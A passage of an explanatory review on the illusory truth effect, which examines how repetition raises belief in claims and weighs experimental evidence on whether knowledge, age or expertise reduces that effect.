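# Does expertise protect people against the illusory truth effect?

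## How repetition raises belief, and how researchers measure it

People tend to rate a claim as truer if they have encountered it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, or simply the truth effect. Reading a claim once in passing is enough to make it seem somewhat truer the next time, even without any argument or evidence for it. Researchers have found the effect with trivia, rumours, advertising claims, opinions and false news headlines, in people from five to eighty years old.

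Researchers disagree about whether repetition has less effect on people who know more, think more carefully or judge claims for a living. Some hold that knowledge protects people, others that it mostly does not, and others that the way a person first reads a claim matters more than who the person is. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how the standard experiment works, partly because "expertise" covers several things and partly because an expert can be far more accurate than a novice and still be just as affected by repetition.

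### The standard experiment

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) first demonstrated the illusory truth effect in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*. They asked people to rate how certain they were that each of 60 statements was true or false, on three occasions two weeks apart. The statements covered areas such as politics, sports and the arts, and were plausible but known to few college students. One true statement was that lithium is the lightest of all metals, and one false statement was that the capybara is the largest of the marsupials (it is a rodent). Some statements appeared in every session and the rest appeared only once. Ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether the statements were true or false, while ratings of the others did not change.

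Most later experiments have two phases. In the exposure phase, participants see some claims, usually while doing something other than judging truth. In the test phase, after a delay, they rate the truth of those claims mixed with new ones. The repetition effect is the mean truth rating of the repeated claims minus that of the new ones. Experimenters show each claim in both phases to some participants and only in the test phase to others, so that a set of unusually believable claims cannot produce the difference.

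Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, measured the effect of repetition over a month. They had 77 people rate 240 trivia statements and kept the 64 true and 64 false ones whose average ratings were closest to the middle of the scale. (One true statement was "The area between the eyebrows is called the Glabella".) British adults then sorted 64 of the statements by topic, such as geography or sports. Immediately afterwards, they rated 16 of these and 16 new ones from 1, "definitely false", to 7, "definitely true". They rated a different 16 repeated and 16 new statements a day, a week and a month later. Across all four tests and 567 people, repeated statements averaged 4.52 and new ones 4.14, a repetition effect of 0.38 points.

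| Delay after exposure | Repeated | New | Repetition effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 |
| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 |
| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 |
| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 |

Truth ratings for new statements stayed the same throughout, so the effect shrank only because ratings for repeated statements fell. After a month, a single reading still raised belief slightly.

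Of the 567 participants, 483 (85 percent) gave repeated statements a higher average rating than new ones. Because each person rated a limited number of claims, some differences would be negative by chance, so the other 15 percent are not necessarily resistant to repetition. The 85 percent figure also doesn't measure the experiment's reliability, which is how consistently it would rank the same people.

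Henderson and colleagues used a pretest to remove any statement that people could identify as true or false, because participants who already know an answer may simply use what they know. This is sensible if the aim is to measure the effect of repetition cleanly. But the standard experiment excludes knowledge on purpose, so its results are weak evidence about people who do know the answer.

### How large the effect is

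Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) provide the best current estimate of the average size of the effect in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. They pooled 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44).

The statistic g (Hedges' g) is there because studies use different scales. A gain of 0.4 is noticeable on a seven-point scale and invisible on a slider from 0 to 100, so meta-analysts divide the repetition effect by the spread of the ratings:

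$$d = \frac{M_{\text{repeated}} - M_{\text{new}}}{SD_{\text{within}}}, \qquad g = J \times d, \qquad J = 1 - \frac{3}{4(n-1)-1}$$

Here n is the number of participants, and J corrects d, which tends to be slightly too high in small samples. With 50 participants, J is about 0.98, so it lowers d by only about 2 percent. A g of 0.37 means the average score for repeated claims is a little over a third of a standard deviation above the average for new ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, the typical score for repeated claims is higher than about 64 percent of the scores for new claims. If repetition had no effect, the figure would be 50 percent.

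The same people usually rate both kinds of claim, so computing the spread requires the correlation between their two sets of ratings. None of the articles reported this correlation. Ye and colleagues calculated it from raw data where they could and otherwise used typical values from other studies. With more extreme substitutes for the missing correlations and standard deviations, the estimate ranges from 0.35 to 0.44.

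The 0.37 already includes a correction for small-study effects. Journals favour positive results, so small experiments that find no effect tend to go unpublished, and those that are published overestimate the effect. An earlier review had found that a suspiciously high 96 percent of illusory truth studies reported a statistically significant effect. When Ye and colleagues plotted effect size against precision, the least precise studies clustered on the significant side, with few null or negative results to balance them. Egger's regression, a formal test for this asymmetry, confirmed it (t(364) = 9.77, p < 0.001). To correct for it, they modelled how the effect grows as studies get less precise, then estimated the effect that a perfectly precise study should find.

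That correction method is less reliable when studies differ a lot, as these do, so the estimate of 0.37 isn't reliable to the second decimal. The evidence that the effect exists doesn't depend on the correction, though. Henderson and colleagues ran their experiment as a Registered Report, which means the journal accepted the plan before the data existed and couldn't reject the paper later for finding no effect.

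News headlines gave a smaller effect, g = 0.17 (0.01 to 0.34), compared with 0.41 for ordinary statements. Ye and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Researchers who work with headlines often do not choose neutral or ambiguous ones, and the look of a social media post may make readers wary. If readers already have some idea whether a headline is true, the smaller effect fits the view that knowledge helps. If the format makes them wary, the effect may be smaller for reasons unrelated to knowledge. The pooled data cannot separate these explanations.

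The results from Ye and colleagues can't settle much else about expertise either. The researchers coded features of the materials and procedure, including the kind of item, the delay, warnings, labels, the response scale and the task during exposure, which mattered a good deal. They did not code what participants knew, how well they reasoned or what they did for a living. They write in their introduction that knowledge and cognitive ability seem to have little impact on the effect, but they base this on individual experiments, so the evidence about these factors has to come from those experiments.

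Ye and colleagues also left out studies that showed a claim several times before the test, although people outside the laboratory may meet a slogan dozens of times. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed participants trivia statements up to 27 times. Participants rated how interesting each statement was every time it appeared, and a week later they rated the truth of old and new statements on a six-point scale. The average truth rating was 3.64 for new statements, 4.26 for those shown once, 4.78 for those shown nine times, 4.72 for 18 times and 4.87 for 27 times. The first showing added 0.62 of a point, and the next 26 together added 0.61. Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic, with each further showing adding less than the last. However, this experiment had only 57 participants and the differences beyond nine showings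 were not statistically significant, so the shape of the curve in that range is uncertain.

Repetition can also lower belief when people notice it being used to persuade them. Hassan and Barber cite an experiment by Koch and Zerback, who repeated one claim about microcredit up to seven times in a newspaper interview. Readers came to see the repetition as a persuasion attempt and trusted the speaker less, which reduced their belief in the claim.

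### Why repetition makes a claim seem truer

The usual explanation for why repetition raises belief is fluency, the felt ease of processing a claim. People process a sentence more easily the second time they read it. Because most of what they hear is true, they learn over the years that ease and truth tend to go together, and so they treat ease as a sign of truth. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it fails when a sentence is easy to process only because an experimenter or advertiser has shown it to them before.

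Some of the best evidence that repetition raises belief by making statements easier to process comes from experiments without any repetition. People rate statements as truer when the print is easy to read or the speech is easy to understand. When participants have learned to associate ease with falsehood, repetition can lower their truth ratings. Henderson and colleagues found that the effect of repetition declined over a month, which fits this explanation because ease should fade with time. However, they did not design the study to tell mechanisms apart, and Ye and colleagues found no orderly decline when they compared studies with different delays.

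People may notice how easy a statement is to process mainly by contrast with other statements. According to *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* (2026), the effect appears reliably only when fluent and less fluent statements are mixed. Ye and colleagues could not confirm this, but they had just five effect sizes from designs in which one group rated only old claims and another only new ones. Repetition may also work through more than one process. *The robustness of repetition-based illusory truth and certainty effects in social media* (2026) describes analyses with diffusion models, which treat a judgment as information accumulating until it reaches a threshold. These analyses suggest that repetition makes a statement easier to perceive, biases people toward affirming it, and speeds up the accumulation of information.

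A second explanation, the referential account, is based on memory. Reading a claim activates concepts the reader already has and strengthens the links between them. When the reader sees the claim again, those concepts are better connected, and the reader takes that coherence as a sign of truth. The two accounts are compatible, and Hassan and Barber treat fluency as a result of this coherence. But the referential account also requires the links to agree in meaning. Udry and Barber, whose work Ye and colleagues discuss, argue that a statement that mentions the same things but relates them inconsistently does not produce the effect.

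On this account, knowing a fair amount about a subject, but not the fact in question, can make a falsehood more believable. *The illusory certainty* (2024) gives the example "The California Condor is the world's largest bird of prey." Someone who knows that California has large birds of prey, and that condors are large, already has several coherent links that fit the claim and nothing that contradicts it. The claim should feel right, although the Andean condor is bigger. It does not follow that partial knowledge also makes a person more sensitive to repetition. One could equally argue that another reading adds less to a network whose links are already strong.

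### Four things that go by the name of expertise

In the condor example, knowing about birds is different from knowing which bird is largest. Researchers in this literature use "expertise" to mean at least four different things, and a person can have some of them without the others.

Item knowledge is knowing whether a particular claim is true or false. Anyone who knows that a capybara is a rodent has item knowledge of that claim, whether or not they are a zoologist. Domain expertise is broad knowledge of a field. A zoologist will almost certainly know about capybaras but may have no idea whether a giraffe's gestation period is 425 days (one of Hassan and Barber's statements), and can then judge only whether the figure is plausible. Analytic ability and style means measured intelligence, together with the tendency to deliberate instead of trusting a first impression. An accountant may be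 strong in both and know nothing about either animal. Finally, there is professional training or role. A fact-checker has been taught to ask whether each claim is true, and may do so out of habit while knowing no more zoology than the accountant.

Item knowledge, domain expertise, an analytic style and a professional role should protect people in different ways, if they protect anyone. People with item knowledge can recall an answer that contradicts the claim. Domain experts can often do the same, and when they can't, they have some grounds for doubt. An analytic style might lead people to distrust the feeling of ease, and a professional role might change what they do with the claim when they first read it. An experiment on one of these factors is therefore weak evidence about the others. For example, a finding that intelligent people show the usual repetition effect on obscure trivia is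 no evidence about doctors reading medical claims, because the intelligent people had no relevant knowledge to retrieve.

### Level and shift

Suppose a novice and an expert rate false claims in the expert's field on a seven-point scale. In this hypothetical example, the novice's average rating is 3.5 for new claims and 3.9 for repeated ones, while the expert's is 1.8 for new claims and 2.2 for repeated ones.

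The expert is much more accurate than the novice, rating even the repeated claims 2.2, well towards "definitely false". Yet repetition raises both people's ratings by 0.4, so expertise has lowered the ratings without reducing the effect of repetition. If knowledge protected the expert from repetition, the expert's rating would rise less, say from 1.8 to 1.9. Statistically, this would appear as an interaction, meaning that the size of the repetition effect depends on knowledge. A study that reports only how well experts and novices tell true claims from false ones measures the level of their ratings, so even a large advantage for experts wouldn't show whether they are less susceptible to the illusory truth effect.

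Equal steps on a rating scale need not be equal steps in belief. With probabilities, for example, a four-point rise from 50 to 54 percent increases the odds by about 17 percent, while a four-point rise from 5 to 9 percent nearly doubles them. Henderson and colleagues analysed their ratings as ordered categories, which avoids treating the gaps between scale points as equal. The problem is greater in studies that compare experts with novices, because experts' ratings sit near the ends of the scale. Someone who already rates a true claim 6.9 has almost no room to go up, so a small repetition effect there may reflect the limit of the scale rather than resistance to repetition.

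### Whether a higher rating is a belief

These findings are all based on ratings, which are weak evidence of belief. Henderson and colleagues found a rating of 4.52 for repeated statements, half a point above the middle of the scale, which indicates a slight lean towards "true" but falls far short of conviction.

Mikell and Powell (2022), in *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?*, take the objection further. Someone who believes a claim also draws conclusions from it and acts on it. If repetition works only through familiarity, exposure need not lead to either. The claim stays in memory and makes a difference only if the person meets it again and someone asks whether it is true. The effect would then be real in the laboratory but much narrower outside it than people fear.

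They then tested this and, to their surprise, found the opposite. They wrote 24 pairs of statements in which a false premise implied that a second statement, its partner, was true or false. For example, the premise that the Tour de France has been held every year since 1903 implies that the race continued through both world wars. In the second experiment, 286 participants rated how interesting the premises were, knowing that some of the statements were false. Later in the session, they rated the truth of the partner statements, which they had not seen before. Exposure to a premise raised the truth ratings of false partners that it implied were true. It also lowered the ratings of true partners that it implied were false, which familiarity cannot easily explain because it should only raise ratings. The estimated effect of implication was 0.38 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.55) on the model's scale,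 compared with 0.53 for the ordinary repetition effect on the premises themselves. In the first experiment, where participants had judged the truth of the premises at exposure, the implication effect was only 0.17, with an interval that extended down to zero.

*Illusory implications* (2025) describes the same pattern in three preregistered experiments and concludes that people accept statements as beliefs by default, even after incidental exposure. Mikell and Powell had also considered other explanations. Participants might half-remember a premise and forget that it came from the experiment, or they might guess that they were supposed to reason from what they had seen. Their measure was still a truth rating given in the same sitting, and neither of their experiments asked anyone to act on a claim. Still, the results make the imaginary expert's move from 1.8 to 2.2 harder to dismiss. That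 expert would reject the claim if asked, but might also have become slightly more willing to accept something that follows from it.

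## The view that knowledge protects

For decades, most psychologists who studied the illusory truth effect would not have expected that expert's rating to change. They assumed that repetition makes a claim seem truer only if the claim is ambiguous, meaning that the reader cannot settle it from memory. In an earlier meta-analysis of the effect, *The truth about the truth*, Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010) wrote that statements "have to be ambiguous", because people otherwise judge them by what they know.

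It was sensible to think that knowledge protects people, because someone who reads that the Atlantic is the largest ocean, but remembers that it is the Pacific, doesn't need an indirect clue such as how easily the sentence reads. Unkelbach and Stahl (2009), in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, similarly treated fluency as a fallback. A multinomial model uses how often people give each answer to estimate how often each hidden mental step decided it. In their model, people rely on fluency only when they fail to recollect whether a statement came from a credible source.

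Unkelbach and Stahl tested the model on very obscure statements. According to Brashier's (2018) dissertation on how people judge truth, *Heuristics for Truth Across the Lifespan*, the model's estimate of the chance that a participant knew the answer was between 1 and 5 percent. Because experimenters routinely left out claims that people knew, they hardly tested the ambiguity assumption.

In a 2006 experiment that Brashier describes, Parks and Toth compared claims about familiar and unfamiliar brands. For familiar brands, older adults showed a slightly smaller effect than young adults, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even the claims about famous brands were obscure (one was that Chapstick contains seven percent wax), so participants knew the products but not whether the claims were true.

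### Statements that nobody believes

Fazio and colleagues tested known falsehoods in 2015 and concluded that knowledge does not protect people. But they still expected people to rely on their knowledge if a statement was implausible enough. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand tested that expectation in the first study of *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News* (2018).

They wrote four statements that everyone would know were false and four that everyone would know were true, and added 20 pieces of obscure trivia, half of them false. The 409 online participants rated how interesting half of the statements were, answered unrelated questions for about two minutes, and then rated the truth of all the statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 6 ("definitely true").

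| Kind of statement | Example | New | Repeated | Repetition effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, false | The earth is a perfect square | 1.11 | 1.13 | 0.02 |
| Known, true | There are more than fifty stars in the universe | 5.66 | 5.59 | −0.07 |
| Unknown, false | Angel Falls is located in Brazil | 3.39 | 3.77 | 0.38 |
| Unknown, true | Billy the Kid's last name was Bonney | 3.79 | 4.12 | 0.33 |

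Repetition raised belief in the obscure falsehoods by 0.38 of a point and in the impossible ones by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.462). The interaction between knowledge and repetition was clear (F(1, 408) = 82.17, p < 0.001), and the researchers had registered their prediction in advance. For the impossible falsehoods, the reported t value implies a standard error of about 0.03, so a true rise of more than 0.1 of a point would be hard to reconcile with the data.

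There were only four impossible statements, though, and critics reply that a rating scale can hide a small shift in belief when nearly everyone answers "definitely false". A bigger problem for the question of expertise is that people need no expertise to reject a square earth, because it contradicts almost everything they know about the planet. By contrast, a doctor's knowledge that a particular drug doesn't work may rest on one or two trials.

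The range of claims on which repetition has no effect also seems to be narrow. In their second study, Pennycook and colleagues showed 949 people real and fabricated political headlines. Fabricated headlines averaged 1.65 on a four-point accuracy scale when new and 1.77 when repeated, so repetition raised belief even in stories that few people believed. Pennycook and colleagues concluded that a claim needs only a little plausibility for repetition to increase belief in it. Someone who thinks that knowledge protects can accept this result, because finding a headline unlikely is different from knowing that it is false. A reader may doubt a story about a president's plans without remembering any fact that rules it out.

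### Older adults and ordinary facts

Most expert knowledge is less certain than the shape of the earth, and only some people know it. *Competing Cues* (Brashier, Umanath and colleagues, 2017) studied facts of this kind by comparing students aged 18 to 22 with adults aged 66 to 83, who generally know more. One experiment had 85 participants and another had 78.

Participants rated their interest in 100 statements, once in Experiment 1 and twice in Experiment 2. Half of the statements were false, such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard". Participants then rated the truth of these statements mixed with new ones, immediately in Experiment 1 and one to three days later in Experiment 2. Finally, they took a multiple-choice test on the false statements. For the leopard statement, the options were the cheetah, the leopard and "don't know".

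The researchers counted a falsehood as known only if that particular person chose the correct answer. Older adults answered 63 percent of the questions correctly in Experiment 1 and 52 percent in Experiment 2, compared with 40 and 37 percent for the students. Because the researchers sorted the claims separately for each person, this advantage in the amount of knowledge cannot by itself explain a difference on known falsehoods. Brashier gives the average ratings, on a six-point scale:

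| Group and falsehoods | Exp. 1: new | Exp. 1: repeated | Effect | Exp. 2: new | Exp. 2: repeated | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older adults, known | 2.62 | 2.72 | 0.10 | 2.14 | 2.28 | 0.14 |
| Older adults, unknown | 3.69 | 4.00 | 0.31 | 3.57 | 3.85 | 0.28 |
| Students, known | 3.06 | 3.31 | 0.25 | 2.77 | 3.12 | 0.35 |
| Students, unknown | 3.94 | 4.17 | 0.23 | 3.89 | 4.15 | 0.26 |

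Older adults were about as susceptible as students to the illusory truth effect when they did not know the answer. When they did know it, the effect was about a third as large in Experiment 1 and half as large in Experiment 2. Knowing the answer did not reduce the effect in students.

Brashier's summary, that older adults showed the effect only when they lacked knowledge, is a little too strong. Repetition raised their ratings of known falsehoods in both experiments. Neither rise was statistically significant, but a small effect could easily go undetected in samples of 45 and 36 older adults. The evidence that knowledge helps older people more than younger ones is weak, because it depends on a three-way interaction between age, knowledge and repetition that was not significant in Experiment 1 (p = 0.153) and only just significant in Experiment 2 (p = 0.048).

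There is better evidence that knowledge reduces the effect among older adults. In a smaller experiment, 21 older adults answered "true" or "false". Repetition increased the share of "true" answers from 48 to 60 percent for unknown falsehoods, but only from 26 to 30 percent for known ones. This time, the difference between the two increases was significant (p = 0.016).

Brashier suggests that older adults may make better use of the same fact because their knowledge is like that of experts, who have rehearsed what they know many times and organised it well, so they can retrieve it with less effort. Alternatively, older people may have got into the habit of relying on general knowledge, perhaps to make up for a weaker memory of recent events.

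Which explanation is right matters a lot for experts. If easy retrieval protects people, a 30-year-old surgeon should resist false claims about surgery much as a 75-year-old resists the claim about the leopard. If the habit protects people instead, the surgeon's training may not help. These experiments can't separate the two explanations, because the test recorded whether people could pick the right answer but not how quickly it came to mind.

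### Repetition as weak evidence

A more theoretical argument for protection is that repetition is real but weak evidence of truth, so a well-informed person should have much stronger evidence to weigh against it.

Repetition is evidence of truth partly because there are more ways to be wrong than to be right. If sources are usually right about the capital of Argentina, and make various mistakes when they are wrong, they will name Buenos Aires more often than La Paz or Lima. People also tend to choose trustworthy friends and newspapers, as *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* points out, so what they hear repeatedly is more likely than average to be true.

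Orchinik, Rand and Bhui (2024), in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, turned this reasoning into a formal model. In the model, a reader estimates how likely a claim is to be true from the number of times it has appeared, the credibility of the source and the claim's prior plausibility. If the source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes errors, giving repeated claims more credence makes the reader's beliefs more accurate. If the source never made errors, hearing a claim once would be enough, and repetition would add no information. If the source mostly states falsehoods, the reader should stop treating repetition as a sign of truth, or even treat it as a sign of falsehood.

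They then tested whether almost 5,000 participants would adapt in this way. Each participant saw 16 headlines over three rounds and reported whether they would like, comment on or share them. In one condition 12 of the 16 headlines were true, and in the other only four were. Participants then rated their belief in 18 headlines on a 100-point scale. Orchinik and colleagues report that repetition raised belief by 2.0 points across all headlines, and that the effect was 1.5 points smaller in the condition where most headlines were false.

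*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* reports in its abstract that a majority of people in the mostly false condition showed no illusory truth effect. But each person rated only six repeated headlines, so many would show no effect by chance alone. The difference between the conditions is better evidence that people adjust how much they trust repetition.

The same reasoning implies that knowledge should help. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, is easiest to use here in terms of odds:

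$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{repeated})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{repeated})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{repeated} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{repeated} \mid \text{false})}$$

The last fraction is the strength of the evidence. As an illustration, suppose that a person is 1.5 times as likely to meet a claim again if it is true as if it is false. One repetition then multiplies the odds of truth by 1.5, whatever the person believed before:

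| Belief before repetition | Belief after repetition | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.0% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 27.3% | 7.3 |
| 50% | 60.0% | 10.0 |
| 80% | 85.7% | 5.7 |
| 98% | 98.7% | 0.7 |

One repetition raises belief by ten percentage points in someone who has no idea whether the claim is true, but by only one point in someone who is 98 percent sure it is false. Both give the repetition the same weight, but the better-informed person has much more evidence against the claim. Raising that person's belief from 2 percent to above 50 percent would take ten repetitions, and each would have to count as new evidence. An advertiser repeating the same slogan does not provide new evidence each time.

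Experts may also have reason to give repetition less weight. A gastroenterologist who knows that people often say spicy food causes ulcers expects to hear the claim again whether or not it is true. For her, the last fraction in the formula is close to 1, so hearing it again should barely change her belief.

Orchinik and colleagues did not make this argument about experts, however. They varied the quality of the source, not the reader's knowledge. They also list a larger effect for implausible statements among the findings their model explains, which seems to count against the idea that repetition should change well-informed readers' beliefs less. The two are compatible if "implausible" means unlikely but possible. In the illustration, belief rises more from 20 percent than from 80 percent, but hardly at all from 2 percent. There is still a gap between how people should weigh their knowledge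 and how they do. Adjusting to a bad source is some evidence that people handle repetition sensibly, but not that they remember to use what they know.

### What this would mean for experts

If knowledge protects people in this way, an expert's resistance should depend on the claim. A cardiologist who reads that the left side of the heart pumps blood to the lungs can immediately recall that the right side does, so repetition should have little or no effect on her. If she reads an invented figure for the number of patients in a trial she has never heard of, she should be about as susceptible as anyone else. General knowledge of cardiology might make her doubt some claims that she cannot settle. But if it only lowers her belief to 20 percent, repetition would still raise that belief by 7.3 points in the illustration above, not much less than the 10 points for someone with no idea.

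A simple comparison of experts with novices could therefore be misleading. Suppose that repetition adds 0.4 of a point to claims people cannot settle and nothing to claims they can. If experts can settle 80 percent of the claims and novices 20 percent, the average effect will be 0.08 for experts and 0.32 for novices. Experts would look four times as resistant, even though repetition would affect both groups equally on any claim that both or neither could settle. If Brashier is right that well-rehearsed knowledge is easier to use, experts should keep some advantage even on claims that both groups know. To find out, researchers would have to test each person's knowledge of each claim.

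This prediction also requires people to search their memory before they judge a claim by how easily it reads. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) supports that order with new experiments. The results from the students who knew about the cheetah are hard to reconcile with the prediction. Repetition raised their ratings of known falsehoods by 0.25 and 0.35 of a point, even though they could choose the right answer later in the same session.

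One possible defence is that picking an answer from a short list takes much less knowledge than recalling it unprompted. Pennycook and colleagues point out that people in the experiments by Fazio and colleagues judged false trivia to be true about 40 percent of the time, even when they could later recognise it as false. People who make that many mistakes are not really sure of the answers, and a specialist's knowledge of basic facts in the field should be much firmer.

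## The view that knowledge does not protect

Other psychologists draw the opposite conclusion from these mistakes. They argue that someone who calls a false statement true, and a little later picks the right answer from a list, had the knowledge but failed to use it. If this happens often, an expert's extra knowledge may offer little protection. In their review *The illusory truth effect*, Udry and Barber (2024) write without qualification that repetition increases belief even in claims that contradict what people already know.

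### Known falsehoods

The experiments behind this view began with *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio, Brashier and colleagues, 2015). Fazio and colleagues deliberately made half of their statements about well-known facts, which participants might already know, and the other half about obscure ones. They chose the facts using norms, which record how many people in an earlier sample answered each question correctly. A fact could count as known if 60 percent of that sample got it right.

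In the first experiment, participants read some statements, then rated the truth of these and of new ones. Afterwards, they took a knowledge check in which they chose between the correct and incorrect versions of each fact. Repetition raised truth ratings for unknown statements, as expected, but also for known ones, including false statements for which the participant later chose the correct version.

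The knowledge check matters because norms record what other people knew. Suppose repetition adds 0.4 of a point to a falsehood's truth rating for anyone who does not know the answer, and nothing for anyone who does. If 40 percent of the participants don't know the answer, the average rating still rises by 0.16, and a researcher who relied on norms would wrongly conclude that knowledge had not protected people. Fazio and colleagues addressed this by also sorting the statements according to each participant's own answers.

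One false statement in the study was "The Minotaur is the legendary one-eyed giant in Greek mythology." The one-eyed giant is the Cyclops. Participants who later showed they knew this still rated the Minotaur statement as truer if they had read it before.

Psychologists call this failure to use what one knows "knowledge neglect". Comparing the two tasks suggests how it happens. The knowledge check shows participants the word "Cyclops". The statement they rate for truth mentions only the Minotaur, which really is a monster from Greek myth, so most of the sentence agrees with what they remember. To reject it, they have to think of the Cyclops unprompted and then notice the conflict.

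*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* uses this difference to argue that the check overstates what participants could recall during the rating. That seems right, but experts face the same difficulty, because they also meet most false claims without the correct answer printed next to them.

People might also fail to use what they know because they aren't trying very hard. *The Role of Motivation and Prior Knowledge in the Illusory Truth Effect* describes an experiment in which a motivational cue made no difference. Repeated claims still seemed more accurate than new ones, even when participants had relevant knowledge available. But a cue in an experiment probably motivates people less than making a diagnosis motivates a doctor.

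Trusting repetition doesn't seem to require much reflection either. Vanderbilt University (2020) describes a study in which Fazio and her team tested five-year-olds, ten-year-olds and adults on 48 facts about nature, mostly from a children's quiz game. The facts ranged from preschool to middle-school level, so adults should have known nearly all of them. Prior knowledge did not protect any of the three age groups. Fazio had reasoned that if people learn to use repetition as a sign of truth by reflecting on their own thinking, five-year-olds should not show the effect, because they are not very good at it.

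### Testing knowledge before or after

Fazio and colleagues tested knowledge at the end of the experiment, which could bias their comparison of repeated and new falsehoods. Reading twice that the Minotaur is the one-eyed giant could make some people unsure of the answer. They would then fail the knowledge check, and the researchers would count that falsehood as unknown to them. The repeated falsehoods that still counted as known would therefore be ones whose correct answers people knew more firmly than those of the new falsehoods.

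A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 60 people know an answer firmly and rate the corresponding falsehood 2, whether or not they have read it before. Another 20 know the answer less firmly and rate the falsehood 3 when it is new and 4 when it is repeated. Across all 80, repetition raises the average rating from 2.25 to 2.50. But if the repeated falsehood makes ten of the less certain people fail the check, the average repeated rating among those who pass is 2.29, and the repetition effect appears to be 0.04 instead of 0.25.

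In that example, testing knowledge late hides most of the effect, but late testing could also exaggerate the effect. Some people might rate a repeated falsehood as true, keep thinking about it, and remember the right answer in time for the knowledge test.

Fazio (2020), in *Repetition Increases Perceived Truth Even for Known Falsehoods*, avoided the problem by testing participants' knowledge before the experimental session. Participants again rated repeated falsehoods as truer than new ones, even when the falsehoods contradicted what they knew. Fazio concluded that the result holds whether researchers measure knowledge before or after the session. Testing first may remind people of the right answers, but that should make falsehoods easier to reject, so it can't easily explain why repetition still raised belief in them.

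### What the ends of the scale can hide

Claims such as that of a square earth seemed to be an exception, since Pennycook and colleagues had found no effect of repetition on them. In 2019, Pennycook and Rand, who had both worked on that study, joined Fazio in arguing that the exception might not be real. They proposed that repetition raises belief in every statement by the same amount, but changes people's answers only when they are close to undecided.

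They showed how this could work with a simulation. Each statement has a plausibility, *p*, on an underlying scale. A simulated person's impression of the statement varies randomly around that value, and the person answers "true" if the impression exceeds 0.5. Repetition adds a fixed boost, *f*, to the impression. With a standard deviation of 0.5 for the random variation, the chance of a "true" answer is

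$$P(\text{"true"}) = \Phi\left(\frac{p + f - 0.5}{0.5}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. As an illustration, the table uses a boost of 0.1, one of the values in the simulation.

| Plausibility of the statement | "True" when new | "True" when repeated | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (people are undecided) | 50.0% | 57.9% | 7.9 |
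| 0.0 | 15.9% | 21.2% | 5.3 |
| −0.5 | 2.3% | 3.6% | 1.3 |
| −1.0 (almost nobody believes it) | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.1 |

Every statement gets the same boost, but an experimenter would struggle to detect it in the third row and have no realistic chance in the fourth.

Fazio, Rand and Pennycook then asked 503 people to judge 80 statements as true or not true, with eight statements from each tenth of the plausibility range. People judged 52 percent of repeated statements to be true and 48 percent of new ones. The effect was largest for statements that about half of the participants believed, and it shrank as statements became more or less plausible than that. If repetition increased belief in implausible statements less than in plausible ones, the effect should peak above the 50 percent mark, and if it increased belief in them more, the peak should be below it. The estimated peak was at 53 percent,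 with a 95% interval from 49 to 59, so there was no clear sign of either.

This is weaker evidence for an equal boost than it first seems. People know that the most plausible statements are true and that the least plausible are false, so if knowledge protects, the boost should shrink at both ends. The three researchers simulated this possibility too, and it moves the peak only a little. A rough calculation with the settings in the table puts the peak at about 54 percent, well inside the interval. Their data therefore fit both an equal boost and one that is strongest in the middle and disappears at the ends. The researchers also had to average plausibility across people, some of whom believed statements that most others rejected.

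Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, looked for the hidden rise directly, using the 16 least plausible of the 80 statements, such as the claim that Benjamin Franklin lived 150 years. The 232 participants, all living in the United States, rated how interesting eight of the statements were, five times each. They then rated the truth of all 16 from −50 ("definitely false") to 50 ("definitely true"), a scale that can show smaller differences than a choice between two answers. New statements averaged −43.57 and repeated ones −41.21, a standardised effect of 0.28 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.40).

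Repetition can raise belief even in absurd claims. But after five readings, the average rating had risen only 2.4 points on a 100-point scale and was still well within the "false" half. Lacassagne and colleagues changed both the number of repetitions and the scale, so they could not tell which change had revealed the effect.

Only 122 participants (53 percent) rated the repeated statements higher on average. Another 45 showed no difference, but their average rating was −49.7, close to the bottom of the scale, so their ratings might not have shown a slight rise in belief. The remaining 65 rated repeated statements lower than new ones. Lacassagne and colleagues suggest that some people may treat familiarity as a sign of falsehood, and they cite earlier work in which repetition made statements seem more likely to have circulated as fake news. The lower ratings could also be due to chance, since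 each person rated only eight statements of each kind. The researchers report that the average difference among these 65 people was significantly below zero, but this is not evidence against chance, because they had selected these people for having a difference below zero.

Unkelbach and Greifeneder, whose work Lacassagne and colleagues cite, gave participants advice about whether each statement was true and described the adviser as anywhere from 50 to 100 percent accurate. Participants followed the more accurate advisers more often, but repetition raised their belief by about the same amount at every level of accuracy, even 100 percent. Some participants may have doubted that any adviser is always right, but the result at least suggests that people can have good information about a claim, use it, and still give some weight to having seen the claim before.

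### Climate claims

Claims about ancient monsters and square planets are unlike those that experts usually have to judge. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) used claims about climate change, a subject on which people have strong views. They recruited Americans online for two experiments and analysed the answers of those who endorsed climate science, 47 people in the first and 110 in the second. In a pilot study, other people had sorted the claims by whether a climate scientist or a climate sceptic would make them.

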